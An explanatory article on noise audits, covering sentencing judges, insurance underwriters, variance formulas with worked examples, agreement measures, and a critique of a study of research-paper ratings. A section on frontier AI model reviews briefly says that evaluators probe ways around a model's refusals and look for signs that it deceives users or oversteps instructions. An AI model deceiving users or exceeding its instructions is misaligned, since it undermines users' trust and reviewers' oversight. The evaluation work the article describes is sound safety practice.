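# Noise audits: how far professionals disagree when they judge the same case

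## Noise, bias and the noise audit

A noise audit is a study in which several qualified people independently judge the same cases and an investigator measures how much their answers differ. For example, underwriters might price the same insurance policy, or judges might sentence the same defendant from the same papers. An assessor is any person or team whose judgment is being compared. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three co-authors named these studies in 2016, but researchers had been running them for decades under other names. The evidence comes from fields as different as courtrooms and fingerprint laboratories.

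### Noise and bias

Noise is unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same. Bias is the average error of a set of judgments. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) illustrate the difference with a bathroom scale in *Noise*, a *Harvard Business Review* article. A scale is biased if its readings are generally too high or too low. A scale that always reads exactly four pounds too low is seriously biased but has no noise. A scale is noisy if its reading changes when the same person steps on it twice, or depends on where the person's feet land. Most cheap scales are somewhat biased and somewhat noisy.

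If a person steps on a scale twice and reads 150 pounds, then 156, they know that at least one reading is off by three pounds or more, even without knowing their true weight, because no weight is less than three pounds from both. If the scale reads 153 both times, it may be accurate or ten pounds off, and a third reading won't show which. To find the bias, the person needs to know their true weight from another source.

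Professional judgments work the same way, and the true answer is often late or missing. Kahneman and his co-authors point out that loan officers may wait several years to see how an approved loan turned out, and almost never learn what became of the applicants they rejected. Their bias can't be worked out in the meantime, but anyone can measure their noise within a day by giving several of them the same application.

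A noise audit can expose unreliable judgment but can't certify that judgment is accurate. If assessors disagree about a case, some of them must be wrong, but they could all agree and still be wrong. The 2016 article illustrates this with four teams of shooters. One team's shots cluster tightly on the bull's-eye, and another's cluster just as tightly to one side of it. Without the target, the two patterns look identical. This limitation matters a good deal in any field where the assessors share their training and tools.

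The word "bias" also causes confusion, because in ordinary speech it means a prejudice or a mental habit. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* (2021), Kahneman told Nesterak that statistical bias is an average error, while psychological bias is a mechanism in one person's mind. Psychological bias can produce either statistical bias or noise. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes note in *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), an editorial on noise for cancer radiotherapists, that the result depends on whether the assessors share the psychological bias. If every manager in a firm marks women down, the firm's ratings are biased. If some managers mark women down and others mark them up, the average may look fine, and the prejudice appears as noise. The usual measure of total error adds the square of the bias to the square of the noise, so equal amounts of each contribute equally.

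Noise is unwanted variation in judgment. Olivier Sibony, who later wrote a book on the subject with Kahneman, stresses the word "unwanted" in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* (2021). If two doctors give one patient different diagnoses, at least one is wrong, and the patient has good reason to want them to agree. People don't want film critics to agree in that way. Kahneman adds that team members with different expertise, each judging a different part of a problem, should not produce identical answers. The concept applies where an organisation wants its judgments to be the same whoever handles the case.

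### How an audit works

A noise audit is simple enough for most organisations to run. Managers or respected staff members write a few realistic cases like those the unit handles every week. Each assessor then judges the cases alone and gives answers precise enough to compare, such as dollar amounts. At the two financial firms that Kahneman and colleagues audited, everyone did the exercise on the same day so that word of it could not spread. The organisers did not tell participants that the study concerned reliability, to keep them from colluding. At one firm, the organisers described it as an attempt to understand how employees think and to make their tools more useful.

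Independence is the condition that organisations most easily lose. Many already gather people to discuss a case, and Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that such conferences would make an ideal audit if everyone read the material and wrote down a judgment first. Usually, though, one person prepares the case and the others settle around that person's view. Sibony gives the example of forecasting next year's inflation. Three colleagues writing separately will give three different numbers, but if the boss speaks first, the other two drift towards the boss's number, and the disagreement that remains can't be measured.

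It is also impossible to find noise by examining a single decision. If an employer turns down a woman because she is a woman, an observer can identify the error from that case alone. But as Kahneman explained to Nesterak, it makes no sense to say that noise caused the error in a particular judgment; one can only say that judgments of that kind vary. He thinks this is a large part of why organisations overlook noise. Another part is that experienced people trust their own judgment and respect their colleagues, so they expect those colleagues to agree with them. The executives in the two firms had guessed that differences would be 5 to 10 percent, but the differences measured in the audits were several times larger.

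### Level, pattern and occasion noise

System noise is the total spread in the judgments that assessors in one organisation or profession make of the same case. An example with two judges and two defendants is enough to show its parts.

Suppose two judges, Smith and Jones, read the same papers on a fraudster and a burglar, and Smith gives both defendants two years more than Jones does. They agree on which crime is worse, and by how much, and differ only in severity. Such variation in how harsh or lenient assessors are on average is called level noise.

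Suppose instead that Smith gives the fraudster five years and the burglar three, while Jones gives the fraudster three and the burglar five. Both judges now average four years, yet each defendant's sentence differs by two years depending on the judge. This is pattern noise, the disagreement that remains after differences in average harshness are removed, and it arises because assessors rank or weigh particular cases differently. Sunstein (2023), in *Using Algorithms in Governance*, gives an example from disability benefits. One judge is reluctant to award them for depression or anxiety but not for chronic pain, and a colleague has the opposite tendency.

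Finally, occasion noise is variation in one assessor's judgment of the same case at different times. For example, Smith might sentence the fraudster to five years, then see the same papers some months later without recognising them and give four. Smith may have been tired or cranky the first time.

Wahid and colleagues treat occasion noise as a subset of pattern noise, which is practical because each assessor in an ordinary audit sees each case only once. If Smith is unusually hard on the fraudster, the investigator cannot tell whether Smith always takes that view of fraud or was having a bad morning. Only an audit that presents the same case again, disguised or after a long interval, can separate the two. The editorial also shows that the scheme carries over well to technical work. One oncologist may consistently draw larger treatment areas around tumours than a colleague (level noise),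 two oncologists may respond differently to a particular type of tumour (pattern noise), and fatigue or time pressure may shift either one's judgement from day to day (occasion noise).

Differences in average harshness are the easiest part of noise to notice, since court staff and lawyers soon learn which judges are severe, but they may not be the largest part. In their *New York Times* essay *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) rank pattern noise, a less intuitive source, as usually the biggest. In their book of the same year they call such rankings tentative, and the proportions probably vary a good deal between professions.

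### Where the idea came from

This line of work began with a complaint from Marvin Frankel, who became a federal judge in New York in late 1965 and had to pass his first sentence within a week or two. Frankel (1986) recalled that nothing in his legal education had prepared him for it, and that almost none of his colleagues were better equipped. The law allowed anything from 0 to 25 years for a bank robbery, and he soon concluded that the sentence depended less on the crime or the criminal than on which judge got the case. In his short 1973 book, *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order*, he called the powers of sentencing judges "terrifying and intolerable" in a society devoted to the rule of law. Time magazine reported that he included himself among those who held them. He proposed a commission to write guidelines, with numerical grading where possible.

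Frankel had no data, as Adelman, himself a federal judge, and Deitrich stress in *Marvin Frankel's Mistakes and the Need to Rethink Federal Sentencing* (2008). They observe that he discussed almost no actual sentences and offered no test for calling a sentence arbitrary. The closest he came was a story about a Judge X, who had decided on a four-year sentence but made it five after the defendant denounced the court. Adelman and Deitrich doubt that this was arbitrary, since the later federal guidelines add nearly 30 percent to the sentence of a defendant who does not accept responsibility. The story alone cannot settle the question, which would require giving many judges the same record, including the outburst, and counting how many added a year.

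Researchers soon ran similar experiments. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reported one to the judges of the federal circuit that includes New York. The Federal Judicial Center, which published the study, summarises the result as substantial disparity both in whether to imprison and for how long. A later experiment presented 16 invented cases to 208 judges. Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984, and a commission completed binding guidelines in 1987. The Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005.

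Adelman and Deitrich also make the deeper objection that sentencing is largely a moral decision, the number of relevant factors is practically unlimited, and no chart can do justice to individual offenders. This is a serious argument against rigid guidelines but a weaker one against measuring disagreement. In an experiment every judge has the same offender, with the same history and prospects, so individual circumstances cannot explain why the sentences differ. Frankel himself did not want the same sentence for everyone who commits the same crime. The objection still holds in that two conscientious judges may weigh the same facts by different moral standards. Whether a legal system should tolerate that is a political question, which no audit can settle.

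For the next four decades, the subject stayed mostly within particular professions. Then a mistake brought it to Kahneman's attention, or at least gave him a good illustration of it. A longtime customer of a global financial services firm accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices, received very different quotes, and took the business to a competitor. Kahneman and colleagues open the 2016 article with this incident, in effect an unplanned noise audit with two assessors and one case, and then report the planned audits.

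*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) extended the argument from insurance and sentencing to doctors, food inspectors and officials who handle complaints, and supplied most of the vocabulary above. Some reviewers doubted that the idea was new. The doubt is fair about measurement, since psychologists had long studied the reliability of expert judgment. Kahneman, who was 87, told McKinsey Quarterly that the book was premature, because an idea of this size would normally get fifteen years of research first.

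### Reviews of frontier AI models

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Reviewers examine what harm such a model could do before its release, and sometimes during training or after release. The developer's own staff usually do most of this work. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also test some models, as do independent evaluators, which are outside organisations that depend on the developer for access.

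Reviewers first check for dangerous abilities by testing whether the model can break into computer networks, help somebody make a biological weapon, or carry out long technical projects with little human help. They set it tasks, score the results and read the transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what the model did. They also test the safeguards, for instance by trying to get around the model's refusals, and look for signs that it deceives its users or oversteps its instructions.

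Several developers have published safety policies with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. The reviewer must then decide whether the model has reached a threshold and whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is low. The developer generally makes the formal decision, and outside reviewers contribute test results or an opinion on the developer's reasoning.

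Professionals make judgments well before they reach a verdict. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes tests that eight countries and the European Commission ran together on AI agents, which are models that plan and use tools to complete a task. Even with public benchmarks, the testers had to choose how many attempts to allow, how much text the model could process on each task, and which instructions and tools to give it. They had learned from earlier exercises that small changes in method can have a large effect on the result.

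They also had to choose the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. At the exercise's default temperature of 0.7, a language model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, which is one reason the testers ran ten samples of each task. Sunstein's claim that algorithms cannot be noisy because they give the same answer every time is therefore true of a fixed formula but not of a model run this way. Every underwriter reads the same file, but an AI model may behave a little differently for each tester, so some of the spread between testers comes from the model rather than from disagreement between assessors.

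Otherwise the vocabulary fits fairly well. One review team may be more cautious than another about every model, which is level noise. Two equally cautious teams may differ over which evidence counts, so that a cyberattack test alarms one and a biology test alarms the other, which is pattern noise. The same team might read the same evidence differently under a tight release deadline, which would be occasion noise. If a model never causes a disaster, the reviewers who called it safe may have been right or lucky. If a developer withholds a model, nobody learns what it would have done, just as a loan officer never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. For now, reviewers' noise is therefore far easier to measure than their bias.

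For any such review, we need to know whether another competent reviewer would have reached the same verdict. A single published verdict cannot show this, however careful the work behind it. A fair comparison requires reviewers to judge the same model on the same evidence, against a threshold worded the same way. If their answers still differ, the difference is noise. Two developers who reach opposite conclusions under differently worded policies may be applying different rules, and a biologist and a security specialist who examine different parts of one model are dividing the work.

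## Measuring disagreement: formulas and a worked example

Suppose three assessors score the risk of one case at 54, 64 and 62 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the true score is 55. Their errors are −1, +9 and +7, and the average of those errors, +5, is the bias. Noise is the scatter of the three scores around their own mean of 60. Its usual measure is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Here the squared distances are 36, 16 and 4, so noise² is 18.7 and the noise is 4.3 points.

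The usual measure of total error is the mean squared error, the average of the squared errors. The three errors give 1, 81 and 49, which average 43.7. That equals the squared bias, 25, plus 18.7:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The equation follows from writing each error as the bias plus a leftover. Squaring that sum gives the bias squared, the leftover squared, and twice the product of the two. The leftovers average zero, so the product term disappears when we average over assessors. Kahneman told Nesterak that the equation is "completely trivial" and that he suspects noise does more damage than bias in many settings, though a noise audit can't test this.

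The equation holds for any set of numbers as long as there is a true value to compare them with. The scores need not follow a bell curve, and the assessors need not be independent. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes a caveat from *Noise* that the equation does not apply to evaluative judgments, such as how severely someone deserves punishment, because nobody can look up the right answer. Investigators can still measure the scatter in such judgments and split it into parts.

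The true value may also vary by chance. An assessor might judge a borrower's risk perfectly and still predict the outcome wrongly because the borrower loses a job. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, gives a formula for this case with a third term for the scatter of the outcomes, which is the error that even the best possible assessor would have. The three terms add up to the total error only if the chance element in the outcome is independent of the assessors' judgments.

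With several cases, it is also important to calculate the bias for each one. Suppose the assessors as a group score two cases five points too high and two cases five points too low. Their average bias is zero, but each case still has a shared squared error of 25.

### When one kind of error costs more

Squaring penalizes a ten-point overestimate and a ten-point underestimate equally, but in practice one often does more harm than the other. If a reviewer underestimates the risk of a dangerous AI model, the harm may be far greater than if the reviewer overestimates the risk of a safe one. One might therefore object that mean squared error is the wrong measure.

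One answer is that estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it are separate jobs. The decision-maker can add a safety margin to an honest estimate. If each assessor adds a private margin instead, the margins will differ and add level noise, and the decision-maker won't be able to tell whether a high score reflects evidence or caution.

Noise also remains costly when underestimates and overestimates have different costs. Suppose each point of underestimation costs 9 units, each point of overestimation costs 1, and the errors follow a normal distribution. With noise of 6 points and no bias, the average cost is about 24 units per case. The organisation can reduce this to about 10.5 by adding 7.7 points to every score, the best margin for that much noise. If it halves the noise to 3 points, the best margin falls to 3.8 points and the cost to about 5.3.

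The objection is partly right, though, because in this example a deliberate bias of 7.7 points reduces the cost, while the error equation counts it only as added error. The claim that bias and noise matter equally therefore depends on squaring the errors, and I would not apply it to decisions with very unequal stakes.

The reason to keep squared error is that, as Heskes proves, it is the only symmetric measure of error, up to a change of variable, that splits cleanly into bias and noise. In a clean split, the noise term does not depend on the truth, the bias term depends only on the central values, and the terms add up to the total. Neither the average absolute error nor a simple count of right and wrong answers splits this way. Some asymmetric measures do, including cross-entropy, a common measure for probabilities (with a small adjustment). An auditor who wants to penalize errors in one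 direction more heavily could choose from that family, though the arithmetic is less familiar.

### Splitting system noise

The next formula needs no true value:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Here are risk scores from three assessors on four cases. The third case is the one above.

| Assessor | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 40 | 54 | 64 | 49 |
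| B | 36 | 50 | 64 | 70 | 55 |
| C | 46 | 60 | 62 | 76 | 61 |
| Mean | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 55 |

System noise² is the variance (the standard deviation squared) of the scores within each case, averaged over the cases. The four variances are 18.7, 66.7, 18.7 and 24, which average 32. System noise is the square root of that, about 5.7 points. The second case contributes more than half of the total, so it's useful to publish the figures for each case as well as the average.

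Level noise is calculated from the averages in the right-hand column. A averages 6 points below the overall mean of 55, B matches it, and C averages 6 points above. The squares of these differences are 36, 0 and 36, and level noise² is their mean, 24.

To find the pattern noise, work out what each assessor would have given if they differed only in harshness. A is 6 points low on average, and the first case averages 40, so we would expect A to score it 34. A actually gave 38, which leaves a pattern error of +4. The full set is:

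| Assessor | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −4 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| C | 0 | +4 | −4 | 0 |

The errors in each row and column add up to zero, but they do not cancel in the measure of noise because the formula squares them. The six squares of 16 add up to 96, and dividing by the twelve cells gives pattern noise² of 8. Adding this to level noise² of 24 gives 32, as the formula requires. Only the squares can be added this way, so level noise of 4.9 points and pattern noise of 2.8 points combine to make 5.7 points.

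This split requires every assessor to score every case, on a scale where a gap of five points means the same thing everywhere. It also treats an assessor's harshness as a fixed number of points across all cases. If an assessor gives very low scores to mild cases and very high scores to serious ones, but is neither harsh nor lenient on average, the formula counts the whole habit as pattern noise. Researchers have used the same split on an experiment in which 208 judges sentenced invented defendants.

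### Separating out occasion noise

Pattern noise has two parts of its own:

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

A retest can separate occasion noise from stable pattern noise. Suppose the investigator presents the same files again two months later. Occasion noise² is half the average squared change between an assessor's first and second scores (half, because both scores vary). If the squared changes average 8, occasion noise² is 4. Subtracting this from the total pattern noise², which is also 8, leaves 4 for stable pattern noise², so each type of noise is 2 points.

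The calculation assumes that the assessors have forgotten the cases and learned nothing relevant in between, and that their passing moods on the two dates are unrelated. Forgetting is the hardest condition to meet. Hai-Jew quotes the book's explanation that people who recognise a problem repeat their earlier answer, both to save effort and to stay consistent. If assessors recognise the cases in a retest, the measured occasion noise will therefore be too small. Also, if B was irritable throughout the first session and scored everything high, that will appear as level noise in the single-session table.

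Researchers can estimate occasion noise without repeating any cases. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, describe a line of research that goes back to 1955. The researcher has one assessor judge many cases and fits a formula that predicts the judgments from the facts in the files. The formula represents the assessor's consistent policy, and whatever it fails to predict is the estimate of occasion noise. In one of their examples, 16 insurance agency managers judged job applicants from files with 66 facts each. The correlation between the formula's predictions and a manager's judgments ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, where 1 would be perfect consistency.

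Inconsistency of that size limits how far any two people can agree. In this framework, the correlation between two assessors' judgments is roughly the match between their policies multiplied by the consistency of each. If two managers had identical policies and a consistency of 0.70 each, their judgments would correlate at only 0.49. The method probably overstates occasion noise, because the unpredicted part also includes the effects of consistent rules too subtle for the formula to capture.

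Doherty and colleagues object to calling the stable part noise. They call it "judgment policy", which reflects an assessor's goals, values, training and experience, and they think differences in policy are often honest differences of opinion that deserve careful examination. They helped the US agency that regulates truck safety after it found that different regions imposed different fines for identical violations. Investigators judged the same cases independently, then saw how much weight each had given to factors such as culpability and past conduct. The extent of the disagreement and the reasons for it surprised the investigators.

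I think this is a good reason to look at stable pattern noise before trying to remove it, but the variation can still harm a trucking company whose fine depends on which investigator turns up. The calculation is the same whichever of the two names we use.

### Correcting for a small sample

The figure of 32 describes these three assessors. The investigator usually wants to know about the whole staff they came from, and 32 is too low an estimate for that. The mean is calculated from the three scores themselves, so on the whole they lie closer to it than to the mean the full staff would give.

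The standard correction divides each case's sum of squared distances from its mean by one less than the number of assessors. Across the four cases, these sums add up to 384. Dividing by 8 (four cases times two) instead of 12 gives a system noise² of 48, so system noise is 6.9 points.

Level noise² and pattern noise² change as well. The pattern errors add up to zero in every row and column, so only (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 of the twelve can vary freely, and pattern noise² becomes 96/6 = 16. For level noise², dividing 72 by 2 gives 36, but some of that is pattern noise that did not average out over only four cases. Subtracting 16/4 = 4 leaves 32, so the total is again 32 + 16 = 48.

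The retest figure of 4 needs no correction, because it comes from changes within each person. Stable pattern noise² therefore rises from 4 to 12, making it three times the retest figure instead of equal to it. Small audits can easily mislead in this way if the analyst mixes corrected and uncorrected figures.

No correction can make up for having only three assessors. If assessors' harshness is normally distributed, a 95 percent interval for level noise in this example runs from roughly 2 points to nearly 40. Adding cases would barely narrow it, because the audit would still include only three assessors.

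### Other measures, and how each can mislead

If scores are normally distributed, two assessors picked at random differ on average by 1.13 times the noise. That is 6.4 points for noise of 5.7 points, and 7.8 points for the corrected noise of 6.9. The twelve pairs in the table differ by 8.7 points on average, which is closer to 7.8.

Kahneman and colleagues reported their audits of financial firms as **relative differences**, a measure executives would understand. The relative difference between two assessors is the gap between their answers divided by the mean of those answers. If one underwriter quotes $200 and another quotes $400, the gap is $200, the mean is $300 and the relative difference is about 67 percent. Averaging over all pairs gives the expected relative difference between any two underwriters who might handle the file.

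The relative difference suits prices, because zero dollars means no money, but it works badly for scores with an arbitrary zero. In the table, assessors differ by more points on average on the fourth case (8) than on the first (6.7), but the relative difference is smaller (11 percent against 16) because the fourth case has higher scores. If the organisation renumbered its scale to run from 100 to 200, every percentage would drop even though no assessor had changed their mind. The percentage is also larger than the noise it reflects, since a relative difference of 50 percent corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 44 percent of the average price.

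The **intraclass correlation (ICC)** is the share of all variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases. The common model, which *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out, treats each score as the sum of an overall mean, a case effect, an assessor effect and a remainder. It assumes the cases and the assessors are both random samples from larger groups. The corrected variances in the worked example are 161 for cases, 32 for assessors and 16 for the remainder, so the ICC is 161/209, or 0.77.

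One common scheme, which appears in *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain*, labels an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent. By that scheme, the three assessors' ICC is good. If the cases had been more alike, with means of 47.5, 52.5, 57.5 and 62.5, and the assessors had disagreed by the same number of points, the ICC would have fallen to 0.43, which is poor. An investigator can therefore raise the ICC just by choosing more varied cases.

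Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, explain this by separating agreement from reliability, which researchers often confuse. Agreement is how close the scores are to each other, and reliability is how well the scores distinguish cases in a particular population. The ICC measures reliability. It also matters which ICC a study reports, because one version ignores differences in average harshness. In the worked example, that version gives 0.91, which is excellent, even though C scores 12 points higher than A on average.

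**Kappa.** When assessors choose categories, the simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree. Some of that agreement could arise by chance, and kappa tries to remove it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two assessors would match if each guessed at random but kept to their usual proportion of each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

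Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give an example in which kappa is low even though agreement is high. Two veterinary eye specialists examined 60 dogs and decided whether the left eye was healthy enough for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88 percent. But one passed 58 dogs and the other 53, so chance alone would produce 86 percent agreement, and kappa is only 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that about half the dogs failed, but kept the agreement at 53 of 60, kappa rose to 0.77.

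The low figure is informative, though people often call this result a paradox. Eight dogs failed with at least one specialist, but only one failed with both. That should worry anyone who wants to catch unhealthy eyes, and the 88 percent hides it. However, a single number cannot show whether the assessors are poor or the category is rare. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for each answer, which here is 94 percent for "yes" and 22 percent for "no".

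*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* also criticises kappa because experts do not guess on every case. Two specialists may both pass most dogs because they recognise that most dogs are healthy, but kappa treats this agreement as if it came from guessing. *Measuring agreement among several raters* reports the same problem in versions of kappa for larger groups.

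With more than two categories, the analyst must also decide how much credit to give a near miss. Vanbelle and colleagues use 33 recordings of babies' heart rates before birth, which two experts classified as normal, suspicious or pathological. The experts agreed on 23 recordings and were one category apart on the other ten. Plain kappa for these data is 0.55. Partial credit for near misses raises it to 0.66 or 0.77, depending on which standard formula is used. The most useful fact in the data is that the same expert gave the more serious rating in all ten disagreements, so the whole disagreement looks like level noise, but you can't see this from any of the kappa values.

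### Noise at a yes/no threshold

Many professional judgments end in a yes or a no, even when the assessor has a finer score in mind. Suppose an organisation acts on any risk score above 60, and let p be the probability that a randomly chosen assessor scores a given case above 60. Two independent assessors disagree if the first says yes and the second no, or the reverse, so the probability of disagreement is 2p(1−p).

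With normally distributed scores, p depends only on how far the case's average score is from the line, measured in units of noise.

| Distance from the line | Probability of crossing it | Two assessors disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 × noise | 16% | 27% |
| 2 × noise | 2% | 4% |

In the worked example, the third case averages exactly 60, and the assessors split two to one. The second and fourth cases are 10 points from the line, or 1.8 times the noise. For these, the formula predicts disagreement 7 percent of the time, and all three assessors agree on both.

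Testing ordinary cases can make an organisation look more consistent than it is on hard ones. Two assessors reach different decisions only when the cutoff falls between their scores. If cases are spread evenly along the 100-point scale and the two scores differ by 6.4 points on average, this happens about 6 percent of the time. An audit of such cases would show 94 percent agreement, even though assessors would agree only about half the time on a case near the cutoff. When reviewers of AI models apply a cutoff set by a sentence in a policy, they may also read that sentence differently. The variance in where they place the cutoff then adds to the variance in their scores, as long as the two are unrelated. Noise of 5.7 points in the scores and 3 points in the cutoff has the same effect as noise of 6.4 points in the scores alone.

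Reducing noise can increase the number of wrong verdicts. Suppose a case's true score is 62, just above the line, but the assessors average 56 because they share a mistaken assumption. With noise of 5.7, about 24 percent would correctly say yes by luck. With no noise, all would score it 56 and be wrong. This is one reason a count of right and wrong verdicts cannot be cleanly split into bias and noise.

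### A real variance split: ratings of research papers

Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, applied this kind of split to 239,521 ratings that 12,649 specialists gave to 193,128 biomedical papers. The ratings come from H1 Connect, a website where invited specialists recommend published papers and rate them good, very good or exceptional.

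Their first model has an effect for each paper, an effect for each specialist and a remainder. Papers accounted for 18 percent of the variance, so the ICC of a single rating is about 0.18. The specialists' average severity accounted for 26 percent. The remaining 56 percent combines pattern noise, occasion noise and the rounding caused by having only three grades. When the researchers added an effect for each journal, the shares became 25 percent for specialists, 10 percent for papers and 5 percent for journals.

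The headline result came from the third model, which let each specialist weight six factors differently. The researchers had condensed these factors from the tags specialists can give a paper, such as new finding, technical advance or good for teaching. They report that specialists now accounted for 61 percent of the variance (11.5 percent for severity and 49.5 percent for individual weights), and that papers and journals together accounted for 7 percent.

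I doubt the 61 percent. If individual weights explained much of what had been unexplained, the unexplained share should have shrunk while the others stayed about the same. Instead every earlier share roughly halved. Severity went from 25 to 11.5 percent, papers and journals from 15 to 7, and the remainder from 60 to 32. This would happen if the variance of the weights had been added to the total instead of coming out of it. The paper's measure of how much variance the whole model explains also suggests this, because it is 42 percent, while the shares other than the remainder add up to 68. The previous model had already explained 40 percent, so if this is right, individual weights added about two percentage points.

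As a check, the researchers shuffled the factors randomly between ratings, and the share for individual weights fell from 49 percent to 0.6 percent. That is good evidence that specialists differ in how their ratings relate to their tags, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect. The specialists also chose the tags themselves, so a tag may describe the specialist's opinion of a paper as much as the paper itself.

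The simpler result, that severity accounts for more variance than the papers do, is on firmer ground, and a separate model that treated the ratings as ordered grades gave a similar answer. But this was not a designed audit, and it has several weaknesses:

- There are only about 1.24 ratings per paper, so most papers have a single rating, and the separation of papers from everything else rests on a minority of the data. When the researchers kept only papers with at least two specialists who had each rated at least two papers, the share for severity fell.
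- Specialists chose which papers to rate. Someone who recommends only outstanding work will look lenient.
- The papers had already passed one filter, since specialists recommend work they think is good. As with the ICC, a narrow range of cases makes the papers' share look small.
- The ratings are signed and public, so a later specialist may have seen an earlier rating, which would make the two agree more than independent judges would.
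- Nobody rated the same paper twice, so the study can't separate occasion noise.

Ward and colleagues also conclude that "the problem is noise, not bias". They tested for bias by gender, country and region, and each explained about 1 percent of the variance or less, which is reassuring about those biases. But these data could not reveal a bias that all the specialists might share, such as overrating fashionable topics. Having a few dozen of the specialists rate the same hundred papers, with the names of earlier raters hidden and some papers repeated, would deal with most of the other weaknesses.

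## Underwriters, claims adjusters and sentencing judges given the same files

The best-known noise audit took place at a large insurance company where Kahneman was consulting. He wanted to know how much the company's underwriters, who set the price of each policy, would differ if they all priced the same customer. The policies were expensive and insured financial firms against fraud. Kahneman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), describes the cases as routine and completely realistic, and speaks of 50 specialists reading a case and putting a dollar value on it. Executives and underwriting experts wrote the cases, according to a rough podcast transcript, Metacast's *Daniel Kahneman on Behavioral Economics*. The audit also covered claims adjusters, who decide how much the company should pay on a claim.

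*How noisy is your company?* (2021), a strategy+business review of the book *Noise*, reports that the median difference between underwriters' prices for the same policy was 55 percent, and between adjusters' payouts for the same claim it was 43 percent. Each percentage is the difference between two amounts divided by their average. A 55 percent difference therefore means one underwriter quotes $100,000 and another about $176,000, and a 43 percent difference means one adjuster pays $100,000 and another about $155,000.

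Kahneman told Contagious that he had also asked the executives how far two randomly chosen underwriters would differ, and that they expected about 10 percent. He and his co-authors later asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, and the median answer was again 10 percent. The survey is good evidence of what executives assume, but it can't show that their firms are as noisy as the insurer, because nobody measured the noise in those firms.

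### How far to trust the company figures

The 2016 article, which Collins summarises on his blog, gave a different set of numbers, covering ten decisions at two financial services firms. It measured noise as the average difference over all possible pairs of assessors. At the first firm, noise on six decisions ranged from 34 to 62 percent and averaged 48 percent. At the second, noise on four decisions ranged from 46 to 70 percent.

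The 2021 figures are medians, and a few very large gaps will pull an average above the median. If the medians are taken over pairs of people, 55 percent corresponds to an average of very roughly 60 to 65 percent, and 43 percent to about 50. If they are taken over cases, they compare directly with the 2016 numbers. Either way, the 2021 figures fall within the 34 to 70 percent range of the ten decisions, so the two accounts are compatible. The insurer may be one of the two firms in the 2016 article, in which case the figures partly come from the same people and shouldn't count as independent evidence. According to McKinsey Quarterly, an investment firm that gave all its analysts the same data found an average difference of 44 percent between any two of them.

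Kahneman and his co-authors never published the insurer's case files, the individual prices or a full description of the method. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a few extreme quotes or one badly written case account for much of the spread, or whether the underwriters took as long as they would over a real customer. They also can't split the 55 percent into level noise and pattern noise. The estimate that the noise cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year came from one senior executive. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that many organisations avoid looking at their noise because it makes people look bad, which also gives firms a reason to keep such data private.

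The broad result is still believable because it recurs across different kinds of decision and in more than one firm, and because the gap between 10 and 55 percent is too wide for a minor flaw in the method to explain. But 55 percent is a poor benchmark for other professions. The evidence on judges is older and much easier to check.

### Fifty judges and twenty real defendants

Partridge and Eldridge ran their 1974 experiment in the six federal districts of New York, Connecticut and Vermont. All 43 active judges and seven senior judges took part. Over six weeks, the researchers sent each judge up to 30 presentence reports, the files in which a probation officer describes the crime and the offender's history. The judges imposed roughly as many sentences as they normally did in half a year.

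The first 20 reports were real, with names, places and dates altered. Chief probation officers chose them from 20 types of federal crime and were told to avoid anything that would strike a judge as unusual. Judges had no say in the choice. No judge received the file of a defendant he had sentenced, so about half the judges received somewhat fewer than 30 reports.

In Case 1 the defendant was a union official over 40, convicted at trial on nine counts of extortionate lending and related tax offences. The most lenient judge gave him three years in prison, and the most severe gave him 20 years and a $65,000 fine. The median sentence was ten years and a $50,000 fine. Twelve judges imposed at least 15 years and another twelve imposed eight years or less, so a couple of eccentric judges can't explain the range. Less serious cases produced similar disagreement. For one illegal entry into the country,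 sentences ranged from three years in prison to a suspended sentence on condition that the defendant leave.

In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether the defendant should go to prison. In the other four, they all chose prison. Even without the five most severe and five most lenient sentences in each case, the judges still disagreed about prison in 12 cases.

Parole reduced the differences in sentence length. A prisoner with an ordinary sentence could leave after a third of the term, so the time until parole eligibility in Case 1 ranged from one year to six years and eight months. But parole couldn't help a defendant whose judge chose prison when a colleague would have chosen probation.

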